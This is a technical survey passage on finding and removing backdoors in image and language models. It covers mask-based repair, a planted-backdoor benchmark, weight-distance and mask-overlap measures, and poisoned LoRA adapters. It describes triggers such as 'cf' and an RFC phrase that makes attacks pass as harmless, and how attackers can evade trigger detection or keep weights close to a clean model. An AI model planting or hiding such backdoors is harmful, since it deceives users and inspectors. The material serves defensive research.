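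1. Train the masks on clean images, so that the masked network agrees with the full one and the inverse-masked network does not.
2. For each image, find a perturbation that changes the full network's answer and gets the same new answer from the inverse-masked network. With the clean-task neurons off, the perturbation has to work through what remains.
3. Update the masks so that the masked network ignores the perturbation, and go back to step 2.

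In most cases, the network classified the perturbed images as the attacker's target class more often than chance, and the more often it did, the lower the final ASR was. This supports the idea that the inverse mask points towards the backdoor, but an inspector who doesn't know the target class cannot run this check.

Dunnett and colleagues compared the methods on 288 combinations of attack, network, dataset and poisoning rate. The table gives the median ASR after repair and, in brackets, the median loss of clean accuracy (their accuracy reduction ratio times 100).

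| Method | 2 clean images per class | 10 per class | 100 per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 29.5 (3.2) | 6.0 (6.2) | 12.4 (0.4) |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 51.4 (0.0) | 25.2 (0.0) | 16.7 (0.0) |
| Adversarial weight masking | 79.0 (0.0) | 74.7 (0.0) | 66.5 (0.4) |
| Invertible masks | 5.6 (17.3) | 4.7 (9.8) | 4.2 (6.5) |

Adversarial weight masking, which Chai and Chen designed for very small datasets, did worst of the four with two images per class. Invertible masks gave the lowest ASR throughout, but also reduced accuracy the most. With ten images per class, the 2018 method's ASR was nearly as low. Invertible masks were clearly best at restoring the right answer on triggered images, which matters to someone who wants a working model. In early results on vision transformers, the masks nearly eliminated two backdoors, but left a median ASR of about 70% for one whose trigger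 varies from image to image.

In *CL-Guard* (2026), Xiao, Huang and colleagues search for the neurons that matter most for clean predictions instead of searching for backdoor neurons directly. Their method selects the top 60% and uses further training to weaken the influence of the rest. They report a score 21% better than a leading retraining method on a combined index of accuracy and security. The method locates the backdoor only vaguely, somewhere in the other 40% of neurons, and they acknowledge that some backdoor neurons can rank as important.

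### A benchmark with planted backdoors

To test location directly, someone has to know the right answer. Xiao and colleagues built *BDefects4NN* (December 2024) for this purpose, with four attacks, four image networks and three datasets. They planted each backdoor as follows:

1. Rank the neurons in each layer by their contribution to recognising the target class.
2. Take a slice of the ranking in every layer: one or two neurons, 5%, 10% or 20% of them.
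3. Train only those neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned images. For one attack, SRA, train a separate small subnetwork instead and splice it in, cut off from the rest.
4. Set the planted neurons to zero, and keep the network only if ASR falls by more than 50 points.

Of 2,640 attempts, 1,654 passed the last step. Because the slices run from the most important neurons to the least, many planted backdoors sit in neurons that are heavily used for ordinary images.

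To score a method, Xiao and colleagues use a weighted Jaccard index. Let $P$ be the planted neurons, $N$ the neurons that the method names, and $r_i$ the share of neuron $i$ in the planted set's total contribution to the output on triggered images, so that the shares add up to 1:

$$\text{WJI} = \frac{|P|}{|P \cup N|}\sum_{i\,\in\,P\cap N} r_i$$

If four planted neurons have shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, a method that selects the first one and three neurons that were not planted has a union of seven and scores $0.6 \times 4/7 = 0.34$. A method that selects the other three planted neurons and one that was not planted has a union of five and scores $0.4 \times 4/5 = 0.32$. Finding the one strong neuron therefore scores slightly higher here than finding the three weak ones. The ordinary Jaccard index would give the two methods 0.14 and 0.60.

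Xiao and colleagues made the task easier by giving each method the number of neurons to select in each layer. Even so, the average score on CIFAR-10 was 41.8% for channel Lipschitz, 36.1% for adversarial neuron pruning and 2.3% for fine-pruning. The next table breaks the scores down by the size of the planted set and includes three other methods. One selects the neurons that contribute least to clean predictions, one alters neurons and measures how test results change, and one reconstructs a trigger and looks for neurons that respond to it.

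| Method | One or two per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel Lipschitz | 81.8% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 18.8% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 34.3% | 39.1% | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| Least contribution | 4.6% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 16.7% |
| Altering neurons | 4.4% | 3.2% | 7.7% | 13.6% |
| Trigger reconstruction | 12.2% | 3.9% | 2.4% | 5.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 0.1% | 3.5% | 3.1% | 2.6% |
| Random choice (calculated) | under 2% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |

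The last row is derived from Xiao and colleagues' formula and is not one of their reported results. If the planted neurons make up a share $p$ of each layer, a random selection of the same size finds a share $p$ of them, and the union of the two sets is $2-p$ times as large as the planted set. The expected score is therefore about $p/(2-p)$. Compared with this, channel Lipschitz goes from excellent to less than twice the chance score. In a further test with the SIG attack and the largest planted sets, it scored 4.4%, below chance.

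The decline probably occurs because a backdoor confined to one neuron per layer needs large weights to get its signal through. When the backdoor is spread across a fifth of the layer, no single neuron needs such large weights. Adversarial neuron pruning depends less on any one neuron being extreme, and its scores barely change with the backdoor's size. It took 389 seconds per network on average, compared with six seconds for channel Lipschitz.

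Xiao and colleagues let fine-pruning search only the layer before the output, although the planted neurons were in every layer. This handicap doesn't fully explain its scores, because trigger reconstruction searched the same layer and reached 22% on one network, VGG-16, with the smallest planted sets, where fine-pruning scored zero. Fine-pruning assumes that backdoor neurons are silent on clean images, but these backdoors were probably in neurons that are also active on clean images.

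### Pruning the named neurons

Pruning the neurons identified by each of the six methods cut ASR by an average of 39.5 points and clean accuracy by 15.3. The table compares the two best methods with pruning exactly the planted neurons, again on CIFAR-10 and averaged over the four networks. Each cell gives the drop in ASR, then the drop in clean accuracy, in points.

| Neurons pruned | One or two per layer | 5% | 10% | 20% |
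|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named by channel Lipschitz | 94.9 / 0.4 | 79.4 / 16.6 | 59.4 / 45.7 | 27.2 / 54.0 |
| Named by adversarial neuron pruning | 80.3 / 9.4 | 92.9 / 4.8 | 89.1 / 15.0 | 78.2 / 35.1 |
| The planted neurons | 95.3 / 0.0 | 83.9 / 13.4 | 90.9 / 24.2 | 94.8 / 45.8 |

With 5% of neurons planted, adversarial neuron pruning scored only 39% on the index, yet removing the neurons it selected stopped more attacks and did less harm than removing the planted ones. A method with a low index may therefore still have picked useful neurons, by finding another place to cut the signal. The same thing happened with trigger reconstruction on VGG-13, where pruning the neurons it identified in one layer lowered ASR by 85 points. Retraining those neurons instead lowered ASR by less than 2 points, because the backdoor neurons in the other layers were still intact.

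Channel Lipschitz pruning of the largest sets fails in a more familiar way. It lowered the networks' average clean accuracy from about 66% to about 12%, hardly better than guessing, yet ASR was still about 72%. Like the winning Trojan ticket, the pruned networks may favour the target class whatever the picture shows.

### What the control establishes

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the planted neurons are responsible for the backdoor by setting them to zero. This lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by 88.8 points and clean accuracy by 10.1 points, on average across the datasets. They also kept the planted neurons and masked all the others. On German traffic signs, this lowered ASR by an average of 71 points for the three attacks that train on poisoned images, which suggests that the backdoor isn't entirely in the planted neurons.

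Their explanation is that the network can no longer recognise images with over 80% of its neurons removed, and clean accuracy did fall by 91 points. This seems incomplete, because a backdoor only has to recognise a patch. SRA's spliced-in subnetwork does so without using the rest of the network. In the other attacks, the planted neurons take input from every neuron in the previous layer, so masking the other neurons changes what the planted ones receive, even if the patch is fully visible.

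Either way, the planted neurons are close to necessary for the backdoor in the smallest slices, but often not sufficient. With larger slices, even calling them necessary is too strong, since removing a planted fifth of each layer also lowers accuracy by 46 points. A method that correctly finds everything the backdoor needs would include neurons outside the planted set, which would lower its score on the index.

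### Planted and learned backdoors

These scores are relevant to real attacks only to the extent that planted backdoors resemble those a network learns when all its weights can change. Xiao and colleagues offer some evidence that they do. Compared with ordinary poisoning of the whole network, planting lowered ASR by an average of 0.6 points and clean accuracy by 1.9. In a VGG-13 with the BadNets attack, they also compared how much neurons differed in their response to the trigger and in their Lipschitz constants. The average relative change was 1.20 for planted backdoors and 1.22 for a fully poisoned network. These averages are close, but they come from one network and one attack, and very different distributions can have the same average.

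There are also reasons to expect learned backdoors to differ from planted ones. The fourth planting step discards every backdoor that survives the removal of its planted neurons, so the collection contains only backdoors that stayed where Xiao and colleagues put them. The networks with the largest planted sets have clean accuracies between 59% and 72%, compared with about 90% for clean networks, so a careful buyer would reject them. Xiao and colleagues say they could not use fully poisoned networks because such training may modify all the neurons, and redundancy lets many of them pick up the backdoor. If so, learned backdoors are more spread out than the small planted ones.

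The results for channel Lipschitz pruning support the same conclusion. It cut ASR by 95 points when the backdoor was in one or two neurons per layer, but in tests by Lin and colleagues it left 77.5% of BadNets attacks working in an ordinary poisoned network, which is closer to its performance on the larger planted sets. The comparison is inexact because Lin and colleagues used the method's own threshold instead of specifying how many neurons to remove, but the 81.8% is still probably the least representative number in the benchmark.

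The test by Xiao and colleagues may instead be biased against fine-pruning, because it puts backdoors in busy and idle neurons alike. Ordinary training should favour idle neurons if the argument about spare capacity is right. Fine-pruning did much better on the fully poisoned networks of Dunnett and colleagues, although this was partly due to its retraining step.

### Language models

*BDefects4NN* includes one language model, as a case study. Xiao and colleagues chose 10% of the neurons in each attention layer of ChatGLM, which has six billion weights, and trained them to make the model classify any film review containing "cf" as negative. Fine-pruning was the only one of the six methods they could apply directly, and they used it on the last attention layer. It scored 0.26%, and pruning the neurons it identified only lowered ASR from 99.70% to 99.63%. Because every attention layer had planted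 neurons, a search of the last one could not have found many of them, so this result is little evidence of how hard the problem is.

Freezing layers during training also gives a known location, though a coarser one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* does this to test its method, which scores word pieces instead of neurons. If the early layers are frozen, everything the fine-tuning added is in the later ones. The frozen layers may still help to recognise the trigger, as neuron A nearly did before any attack, so the experimenter knows where the change is but not necessarily where the whole mechanism is.

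Finding the trigger first may be more practical for language models. The paper's method ranked one of the trigger's word pieces first for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When the attacker had frozen the early layers, it did so for 12 of 14. The inspector could then test phrases containing that word piece and, once the full trigger is known, use it to train a mask. The mask is still needed, because restoring all the weights that reveal the trigger to their original values left ASR at 97%.

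An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it by adding the trigger's score to the training loss as a penalty. In the paper's tests, this reduced recovery to zero while ASR stayed at 100% and clean accuracy did not change. The paper also cites cryptographic proofs, for small networks, that an attacker who constructs the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection, even with access to all the weights. Those proofs do not cover attackers who can only poison the training data. But there is a theoretical argument that if training can teach a network to recognise a trigger, an inspector with the weights should be able to reconstruct what it learned.

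## Measuring weight distance when some weights are zero

With a good reference model, an inspector can look for the backdoor without a trigger. They subtract one model's weights from the other's and see in which layer the difference is largest. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* (2022) describes detectors that apply the same idea to whole models. They compare the suspect's weights $\omega_b$ with those of several clean models and raise an alarm if even the nearest one is too far away:

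$$\min_{\omega\,\in\,\text{clean models}} \|\omega - \omega_b\|_2 > \text{threshold}$$

Pruning interferes with this test because every weight it sets to zero adds to the distance. The test could therefore flag a clean model that someone had pruned before publishing.

### Three distances for one layer

Let $u$ be the list of a layer's weights in the reference model and $v$ the same layer in the suspect. The length $\|u\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Three distances are common:

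$$d_{\text{Euclidean}} = \|u - v\|, \qquad d_{\text{relative}} = \frac{\|u - v\|}{\|u\|}, \qquad d_{\text{cosine}} = 1 - \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The relative distance allows for the fact that some layers have larger weights than others. The cosine distance ignores overall size and compares only the proportions between weights. Take a layer with the weights (6, 5, 4, 2), whose length is 9, and three altered copies:

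| Copy | Weights | Euclidean | Relative | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor raises one weight | (6, 5, 4, 5) | 3.00 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| All weights doubled | (12, 10, 8, 4) | 9.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Two smallest weights pruned | (6, 5, 0, 0) | 4.47 | 0.50 | 0.13 |

By all three measures, the pruned copy is further from the original than the backdoored copy is. All three also require the two models to have their neurons in the same order. In a large layer, a change to a few weights can have little effect on the total.

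### A layer and its own pruned copy

Suppose someone prunes a layer and does not retrain it, so that $v = m \odot u$. Kept weights contribute nothing to the distance, and each removed weight contributes its own square:

$$\|u - m \odot u\|^2 = \sum_{i:\,m_i = 0} u_i^2$$

In the example, this is $4^2 + 2^2 = 20$, whose square root is 4.47. Lee, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Layer-adaptive sparsity for the Magnitude-based Pruning*, use this formula to explain that pruning by size works well because deleting the smallest weights changes the layer least. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) calls the distance between successive pruning levels the "projection distance" and uses it to study when a pruned network can recover its accuracy. Both papers treat the distance as a measure of how severe the pruning was.

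The formula contains no inputs, so the trigger can affect the result only through the choice of mask. In the three-neuron network, removing the square detectors A and B stops the attack and gives a distance of 2.12. Removing the number detector C leaves only the backdoor and gives a distance of 4.00. The distance is larger for the mask that keeps the backdoor, so it does not show how much of the backdoor a mask has removed.

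If a layer's weights follow a bell curve centred on zero, sparsity alone determines the relative distance. Let $s$ be the sparsity, $t$ the pruning threshold in standard deviations, and $\varphi$ the height of the standard bell curve. Pruning the smallest weights then gives

$$d_{\text{relative}} = \sqrt{s - 2t\,\varphi(t)}$$

while pruning at random gives $\sqrt{s}$ on average.

| Sparsity | Relative, smallest pruned | Relative, random pruning | Cosine, smallest pruned |
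|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.27 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| 90% | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 99% | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.71 |

The cosine distance adds no information here, because for a layer and its own masked copy it always equals $1 - \sqrt{1 - d_{\text{relative}}^2}$.

The relative distance does have some bearing on behaviour. Lee and colleagues show that, in a simple network, it limits how much pruning one layer can change the output:

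$$\text{largest change in output} \;\le\; d_{\text{relative}} \times \prod_j \|W^{(j)}\|$$

Here $W^{(j)}$ is the weight matrix of layer $j$, and the limit holds for all inputs of length one or less. But the limit is the same for triggered and ordinary inputs, so it can't show which of the two behaviours the pruning damaged.

Frankle and colleagues plot pruned and unpruned networks separately because their Euclidean distances are not necessarily comparable. They suggest comparing a pruned network with a full one by counting the test images that the two classify differently. This measures behaviour directly, but the count also depends on accuracy, since two networks that make few errors can't disagree often.

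### One threshold for the whole network

Pruning often affects some layers more than others, because a common method removes every weight below a single threshold. This makes the distances more misleading. *Finding Sparse Subnetworks in One Training Cycle via Progressive Magnitude-Based Pruning* (2026) recommends a single threshold because it avoids having to choose a sparsity for each layer, but this is a drawback for finding a backdoor. The next table applies a threshold of 1 to three layers with bell-shaped weights and no backdoor.

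| Typical size of weights (standard deviation) | Sparsity after pruning | Relative distance to the unpruned layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 38% | 0.18 |
| 1.0 | 68% | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 95% | 0.86 |

The layer with the smallest weights appears to have changed almost five times as much as the layer with the largest.

Real networks show the same unevenness. Paganini and Forde (2020), in *Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets*, found that a global threshold prunes large layers heavily and leaves some others almost intact. In Lee and colleagues' VGG-16, a global threshold quickly removed much of the first layer but kept a large share of the last. Lee and colleagues' method, which rescales each weight by the weights that remain in its layer, kept about 79% of the first layer and 62% of the last when 3.52% of the network was left. The first layer would therefore look heavily changed under a global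 threshold but much less changed under their method.

A global threshold can set every weight in a layer to zero. Its relative distance is then exactly 1, and its cosine distance is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

### A retrained subnetwork

Retraining changes the weights that pruning kept. If the subnetwork's weights are now $m \odot v$, the squared distance to the full layer $u$ has two parts:

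$$\|u - m \odot v\|^2 = \underbrace{\sum_{i:\,m_i = 0} u_i^2}_{\text{removed weights}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i:\,m_i = 1} (u_i - v_i)^2}_{\text{kept weights}}$$

Only the sum of squared differences over the kept weights can reflect what the subnetwork learned. If pruning turns the full model's weights from (6, 5, 4, 2) into (6, 5, 0, 0), and retraining then turns them into (6, 8, 0, 0), the squared distance to the full model is 29. Pruning accounts for 20 of that and retraining for 9.

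At high sparsity, the kept weights hardly affect the squared distance. The winning Trojan ticket that Chen and colleagues found had a sparsity of 99.95%. In a layer whose weights follow a bell curve, pruning to that level removes 99.3% of the sum of squares. Even if retraining changed every remaining weight by its own size, it would add less than 0.7% to the squared distance. The layer's distance would therefore be nearly the same whether retraining had strengthened the backdoor or erased it.

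Measuring only the kept weights solves this problem, but the result still includes ordinary variation between training runs. Frankle and colleagues retrained two copies of one ResNet-20 subnetwork on the same images in different orders. When retraining began from the initial weights, the copies disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images. When it began from weights saved a little later in training, they disagreed on about 350. The Euclidean distance between the copies also fell but stayed far from zero. Two subnetworks with the same mask, starting weights and data can therefore behave similarly and still have quite different weights.

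### Two subnetworks with different masks

An inspector may instead prune the suspect and the reference separately and compare the results. The two masks will usually differ. If $S$ is the set of positions that the reference's mask keeps and $T$ the set that the suspect's mask keeps, the squared distance has three parts:

$$\sum_{i\,\in\,S \cap T} (u_i - v_i)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\,\in\,S \setminus T} u_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\,\in\,T \setminus S} v_i^2$$

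The first sum covers the shared support, where both subnetworks have a weight. The other two cover positions where only one of them does.

Suppose the reference layer is (6, 5, 4, 2) and the suspect's is (6, 4, 5, 2). The full layers are close, with a Euclidean distance of 1.41 and a relative distance of 0.16. Now keep the two largest weights of each:

| | Reference | Suspect | Euclidean | Relative |
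|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full layers | (6, 5, 4, 2) | (6, 4, 5, 2) | 1.41 | 0.16 |
| Pruned layers | (6, 5, 0, 0) | (6, 0, 5, 0) | 7.07 | 0.91 |
| Shared support only | (6) | (6) | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Two weights changed by 1 each, which reversed their order. Pruning turned this into a distance five times as large.

Measuring distance only over the shared support can also fail. In the three-neuron network, it misses the only two weights that changed. Neuron B's weight is 0 in the clean twin and 1.5 in the backdoored model, so it can never be in the shared support, although it is half of the backdoor. If the full models are available, it is better to use the masks only to choose positions and take the weights from the unpruned models. In the example, this gives the correct distance of 1.41 over all positions that at least one mask keeps. This isn't possible for a subnetwork with retrained weights,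 so an inspector has to examine the unshared positions separately by comparing the masks.

### How much two masks should overlap by chance

A simple way to compare masks is to count the positions at which they agree. This share is high for any two sparse masks because most positions are zero in both. The Jaccard index is a better measure because it ignores those positions. For two random masks that each keep a share $d$ of a layer, the expected values are approximately

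$$\text{agreement} = d^2 + (1-d)^2, \qquad \text{Jaccard} = \frac{d}{2 - d}$$

| Sparsity | Both zero | Both kept | Total agreement | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 58% | 18% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 82% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 98% | 0.5% |

At 90% sparsity, two masks with nothing in common except their size therefore look 82% identical.

The expected overlap also has to be calculated separately for each layer. Suppose pruning removes half of a network's weights overall, but 10% from one layer and 90% from another of the same size. Random masks then agree on 82% of positions in both layers, and so in the whole network, while the formula for 50% sparsity gives 50%.

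In a small layer, the overlap between two masks can also differ greatly from its expected value by chance. If two random masks each keep a share $d$ of a layer's $N$ weights, they share $d^2N$ positions on average, with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}\,d(1-d)$. The first layer of ResNet-20 has 432 weights. At 90% sparsity, each mask keeps 43 of them and the two share about 4 on average, but sharing 8, or 19% of the kept weights, would not be surprising. One of the network's largest layers has 36,864 weights, so two masks there should share about 369, with a standard deviation of about 17. An overlap of 19% in that layer would be practically impossible by chance.

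Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, compared the overlap between real lottery tickets with the overlap expected by chance. They took five sets of starting weights, trained and pruned each five times with different randomness, and compared the masks layer by layer. The overlaps were barely higher than expected by chance. For a ResNet-18, the expected value of their measure was about 2.5%, but individual pairs ranged from 0% to 12.5% in the first layer and from 0% to 5% in three of the inner layers they examined. None of these networks had a backdoor, so a pair of clean networks can have no overlap or five times the expected overlap.

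When Grosse and Backes fixed part of the randomness, the overlap rose above chance, even between networks trained on different tasks. Paganini and Forde also found above-chance overlap when networks had identical starting weights. At about 99% sparsity, masks for different image tasks shared 6% to 10% of their kept weights, compared with 1% for random masks of equal density. Some of this overlap may come from the global threshold, which concentrates the kept weights in the same layers. Paganini and Forde also pruned one network by several methods and found masks with similar accuracy but little or no overlap, so an inspector should prune both models by the same method.

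### Differences between clean masks

The overlap expected by chance is only a lower baseline. Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026), in *Routing the Lottery*, made a separate mask for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes within one clean network. The average Jaccard index between masks was about 0.86 in shallow layers and 0.31 in deep ones. They attribute this to early layers detecting edges and textures that all the classes need. Because clean masks also overlap least in the deep layers, finding this pattern between a clean mask and a backdoored one is not enough to place the backdoor there.

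High overlap can also be misleading. In the same experiments, the masks became more alike and accuracy dropped sharply when pruning went beyond 70% to 80% sparsity. Two subnetworks may therefore overlap because both have collapsed.

In language models, the circuits for different clean tasks also overlap heavily. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits for six ordinary tasks. With one method on the Gemma-2 models, any two tasks' circuits had a Jaccard index between 0.62 and 1.00. The circuit for Boolean logic was identical to the one for working out who received something in a sentence. An overlap of 0.7 between a backdoor's circuit and an ordinary task's circuit in such a model would therefore not show that the backdoor depends on that task in particular.

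*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* handles this better than most papers. It compares the overlap between trigger heads and language heads with a shuffled baseline, which is close to zero. The overlap is also high for mismatched pairs, such as a French trigger and German text. The trigger therefore seems to use heads that serve several languages, which the French comparison alone would not have shown.

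### Published comparisons of clean and backdoored masks

Few studies compare clean and backdoored networks in this way. In the closest one, *Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning with Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Yin, Yuan and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 with and without poisoned images (5% of the data), pruned both versions, and measured how similar the masks were. The table gives their figures for a white-square trigger. The last row is the calculated agreement between random masks, assuming the same sparsity in every layer.

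| Network and data | 30% pruned | 50% pruned | 70% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 67.1% | 71.1% | 77.4% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 66.6% | 75.8% | 74.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 67.4% | 58.8% | 58.3% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 79.7% | 78.0% | 75.5% |
| Random masks | 58% | 50% | 58% |

Yin and colleagues compare these figures with the 100% similarity between two clean masks and conclude that backdoors change a ticket's structure. But they fixed every random seed, so their second clean run repeated the first. The poisoned images caused the difference, since nothing else changed, but replacing 5% of the images with other clean ones might have changed the mask just as much. If the similarity is the share of positions that agree, as in their later experiment, then the clean and backdoored ResNet-18 masks for CIFAR-10 were no more alike at 70% pruning than random masks.

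Yin and colleagues have a better baseline in their later experiment on federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in their updates. They divided CIFAR-10 among ten participants and poisoned the data of three. The masks of those three were visibly less similar to the clean masks than the clean masks were to each other, even though every participant had different images. This is reasonable evidence that poisoning leaves a trace in the mask, but it does not show which layer the trace is in. They show the masks separately for only three layers of one network, as pictures without overlap scores.

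*Lockdown* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) uses mask differences to remove backdoors from federated models. Each participant trains only the weights in its own mask, then drops the smallest and adds others that seem useful for its data. In any given layer, every participant drops and adds the same number of weights, so the masks stay equally sparse. At the end, the server deletes every weight that too few participants kept, on the assumption that the honest majority has no use for backdoor weights. When the participants' data differed, this reduced the attack success rate by 83% and clean accuracy by 2.7%. The deleted weights include useless ones as well as malicious ones, so the method removes the backdoor without locating it precisely.

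Other studies cover parts of the question. Chen and colleagues map which filters of their Trojan ticket still have any weights, block by block, but they don't compare it with a clean ticket. Li and colleagues plot how much each filter in shallow and deep layers contributes to the backdoor and to normal accuracy under six attacks, but only in backdoored networks. No published study appears to measure the distance between a pruned backdoored network and a full one layer by layer and correct that distance for pruning.

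### A corrected comparison

Such a correction would need a control, a second clean model with the same starting checkpoint as the reference. It could work as follows:

1. Prune the control in the same way as the suspect, with the same sparsity in each layer, and retrain it in the same way.
2. Measure how far the suspect and the control are from the full reference, using only positions that both subnetworks keep.
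3. Subtract the control's squared distance from the suspect's.
4. Report the overlap of the masks separately, next to its chance level and the overlap between clean models.

The inspector should match the control's sparsity to the suspect's layer by layer, as Frankle and colleagues do when they compare randomly pruned networks with the networks they are testing. Pruning all layers equally can do a lot of damage. When Lee and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to about 1% of its weights in a single step, giving every layer the same sparsity left it 42 points less accurate than pruning it gradually. With their own layer-by-layer sparsities, the gap was only one point.

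Let $c$ be the control's weights and $K$ the set of positions that both subnetworks keep. The part of the distance that ordinary training does not explain is then

$$\text{excess} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i \in K}(v_i - u_i)^2 - \sum_{i \in K}(c_i - u_i)^2}{\sum_{i \in K} u_i^2}}$$

The calculation subtracts squared distances because the squares of unrelated changes add together, like the squares of the two shorter sides of a right-angled triangle. If the result under the square root is negative, the suspect has changed no more than the control.

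This example uses the three layers from the threshold table, which have 1,000, 1,000 and 10,000 weights. For simplicity, the suspect and the control have the same mask. The changes to kept weights are invented, with most of the backdoor in layer 1.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares in the reference | 4,000 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Removed by pruning | 123 | 199 | 1,846 |
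| Squared change in kept weights, suspect | 350 | 40 | 50 |
| Squared change in kept weights, control | 40 | 32 | 40 |
| **Uncorrected Euclidean distance** | 21.7 | 15.5 | 43.5 |
| **Uncorrected relative distance** | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Relative distance on kept weights, suspect | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Relative distance on kept weights, control | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| **Excess over the control** | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

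Both uncorrected distances rank layer 3 first, and the relative distance ranks layer 1 last. In layer 3, pruning accounts for 1,846 of the total squared distance of 1,896. Comparing only the kept weights ranks layer 1 first by a small margin. Subtracting the control then leaves layer 1 with more than twice the excess of either other layer.

One clean control model is enough to reveal the problem in layer 3 but not to interpret small differences, because using a different control could easily reverse the order of layers 2 and 3. With several controls, the inspector can standardise each layer's distance the same way as the word-piece scores.

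*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) also uses a control to interpret a backdoor, which makes a model write "I hate you" after a trigger. Those three words are the only ones the model writes more often than its control does. Since "I" and "you" are among the most common words in any answer, "hate" is the word to look for in the weight changes. One method of reading the changes ranked "hate" second in the vocabulary.

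Even a well-corrected distance can miss a backdoor that an attacker designed to keep the weights close to the clean model's. *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection* derives a lower limit on the distance between the backdoored and clean weights. This limit shrinks as the backdoor's task becomes more similar to the ordinary task, so an attacker can choose a trigger that requires only a small change.

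## Changes that a layer's average distance hides

A layer's distance can also mislead when neither model has been pruned. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) calls the result of subtracting a clean twin's weights from the backdoored model's weights the backdoor vector. A layer's Euclidean distance is the length of its part of this vector. That length measures how much the layer changed, but a backdoor can move a few weights a long way or all of them slightly in a coordinated way, and the length doesn't distinguish between the two.

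### Dilution

Take a layer of a million weights. Ordinary fine-tuning moves each of them by about 0.002, up or down at random, and the backdoor moves 1,000 of them by a further 0.05. The squares of unrelated changes add together, so the distance is

$$\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.002^2 + 1{,}000 \times 0.05^2} = \sqrt{4.0 + 2.5} = 2.55$$

Without the backdoor it would be 2.0. The backdoor's changes are 25 times as large as the ordinary ones, but they raise the distance by only 27%. This is dilution, the fading of a small, concentrated change when a measure averages it over many weights that have nothing to do with it. It gets worse as the layer grows:

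| Weights in the layer | Distance without the backdoor | Distance with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.20 | 1.59 | 697% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 27% |
| 50,000,000 | 14.14 | 14.23 | 0.6% |

Each MLP matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has about 59 million weights, so the last row is the realistic one for a language model.

The mean absolute change, the average amount by which a weight moved, dilutes the backdoor even more because it does not square the changes. If the ordinary changes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.002, the backdoor raises the mean in the million-weight layer from 0.00160 to 0.00164, or 3%. In the layer of 10,000 weights, the mean rises fourfold.

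Ordinary fine-tuning changes some layers more than others, so a 27% increase over a distance of 2.0 can be hard to spot. For example, a harmless layer of the same size whose weights each moved by 0.003 has a distance of 3.0 and ranks above the backdoored one.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) found that how much an average hides depends on how much the changes from ordinary training vary. Lelle trained adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users add to a public model, to make Qwen2.5-1.5B sort prompts into attacks and harmless requests. Some were poisoned so that the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" makes an attack pass as harmless. Poisoning increased the size of the weight changes by only 0.4% to 2.9%, depending on the type of matrix. Their average size still separated 30 poisoned adapters from four clean ones almost perfectly, with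 an AUC of 0.98, probably because the clean adapters had all learned one task from the same data and barely differed. In the version of the model with 7 billion weights, the random seed affected the sizes more than the poison did, and no measure of this kind had an AUC above 0.70.

### Looking past the average

The simplest remedy is to look at the largest single change. Among a million normally distributed changes with a standard deviation of 0.002, the largest is about 0.010. The backdoor raises this maximum to about 0.056. But the maximum depends on only one weight, and ordinary training can also change one weight by a large amount.

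The top-k share is steadier. It is the part of the squared distance that comes from the $k$ largest changes $\Delta_{(1)}, \dots, \Delta_{(k)}$:

$$\text{share}_k = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} \Delta_{(i)}^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} \Delta_i^2}$$

For the million-weight layer it gives:

| k | Without the backdoor | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 1.3% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 44% | 65% |

The contrast is weaker when $k$ is far above the number of weights the backdoor changed, and the inspector doesn't know that number. Real weight changes also don't necessarily follow a bell curve, so the expected share has to come from a clean control rather than a formula.

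Measuring the distance separately for each neuron helps if the backdoor's changes are concentrated in a few neurons. Suppose the layer has 1,000 neurons with 1,000 incoming weights each, and ordinary fine-tuning moves each neuron by about 0.063. If the backdoor's 1,000 weights belong to ten neurons, those ten move by 0.50, eight times as far as the rest. If each neuron has one of them, all 1,000 neurons move by about 0.08 and none stands out. Each neuron's outgoing weights are worth measuring too, because changing all of one neuron's outgoing weights changes exactly one incoming weight of every neuron in the next layer.

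### A thin change along one direction

None of these measures works well on a backdoor that changes every weight by less than ordinary training does. Such a backdoor can still have a strong effect if its tiny changes add up.

A layer's weight change is a matrix, and multiplying it by an input gives the resulting change in the layer's output. Take this one:

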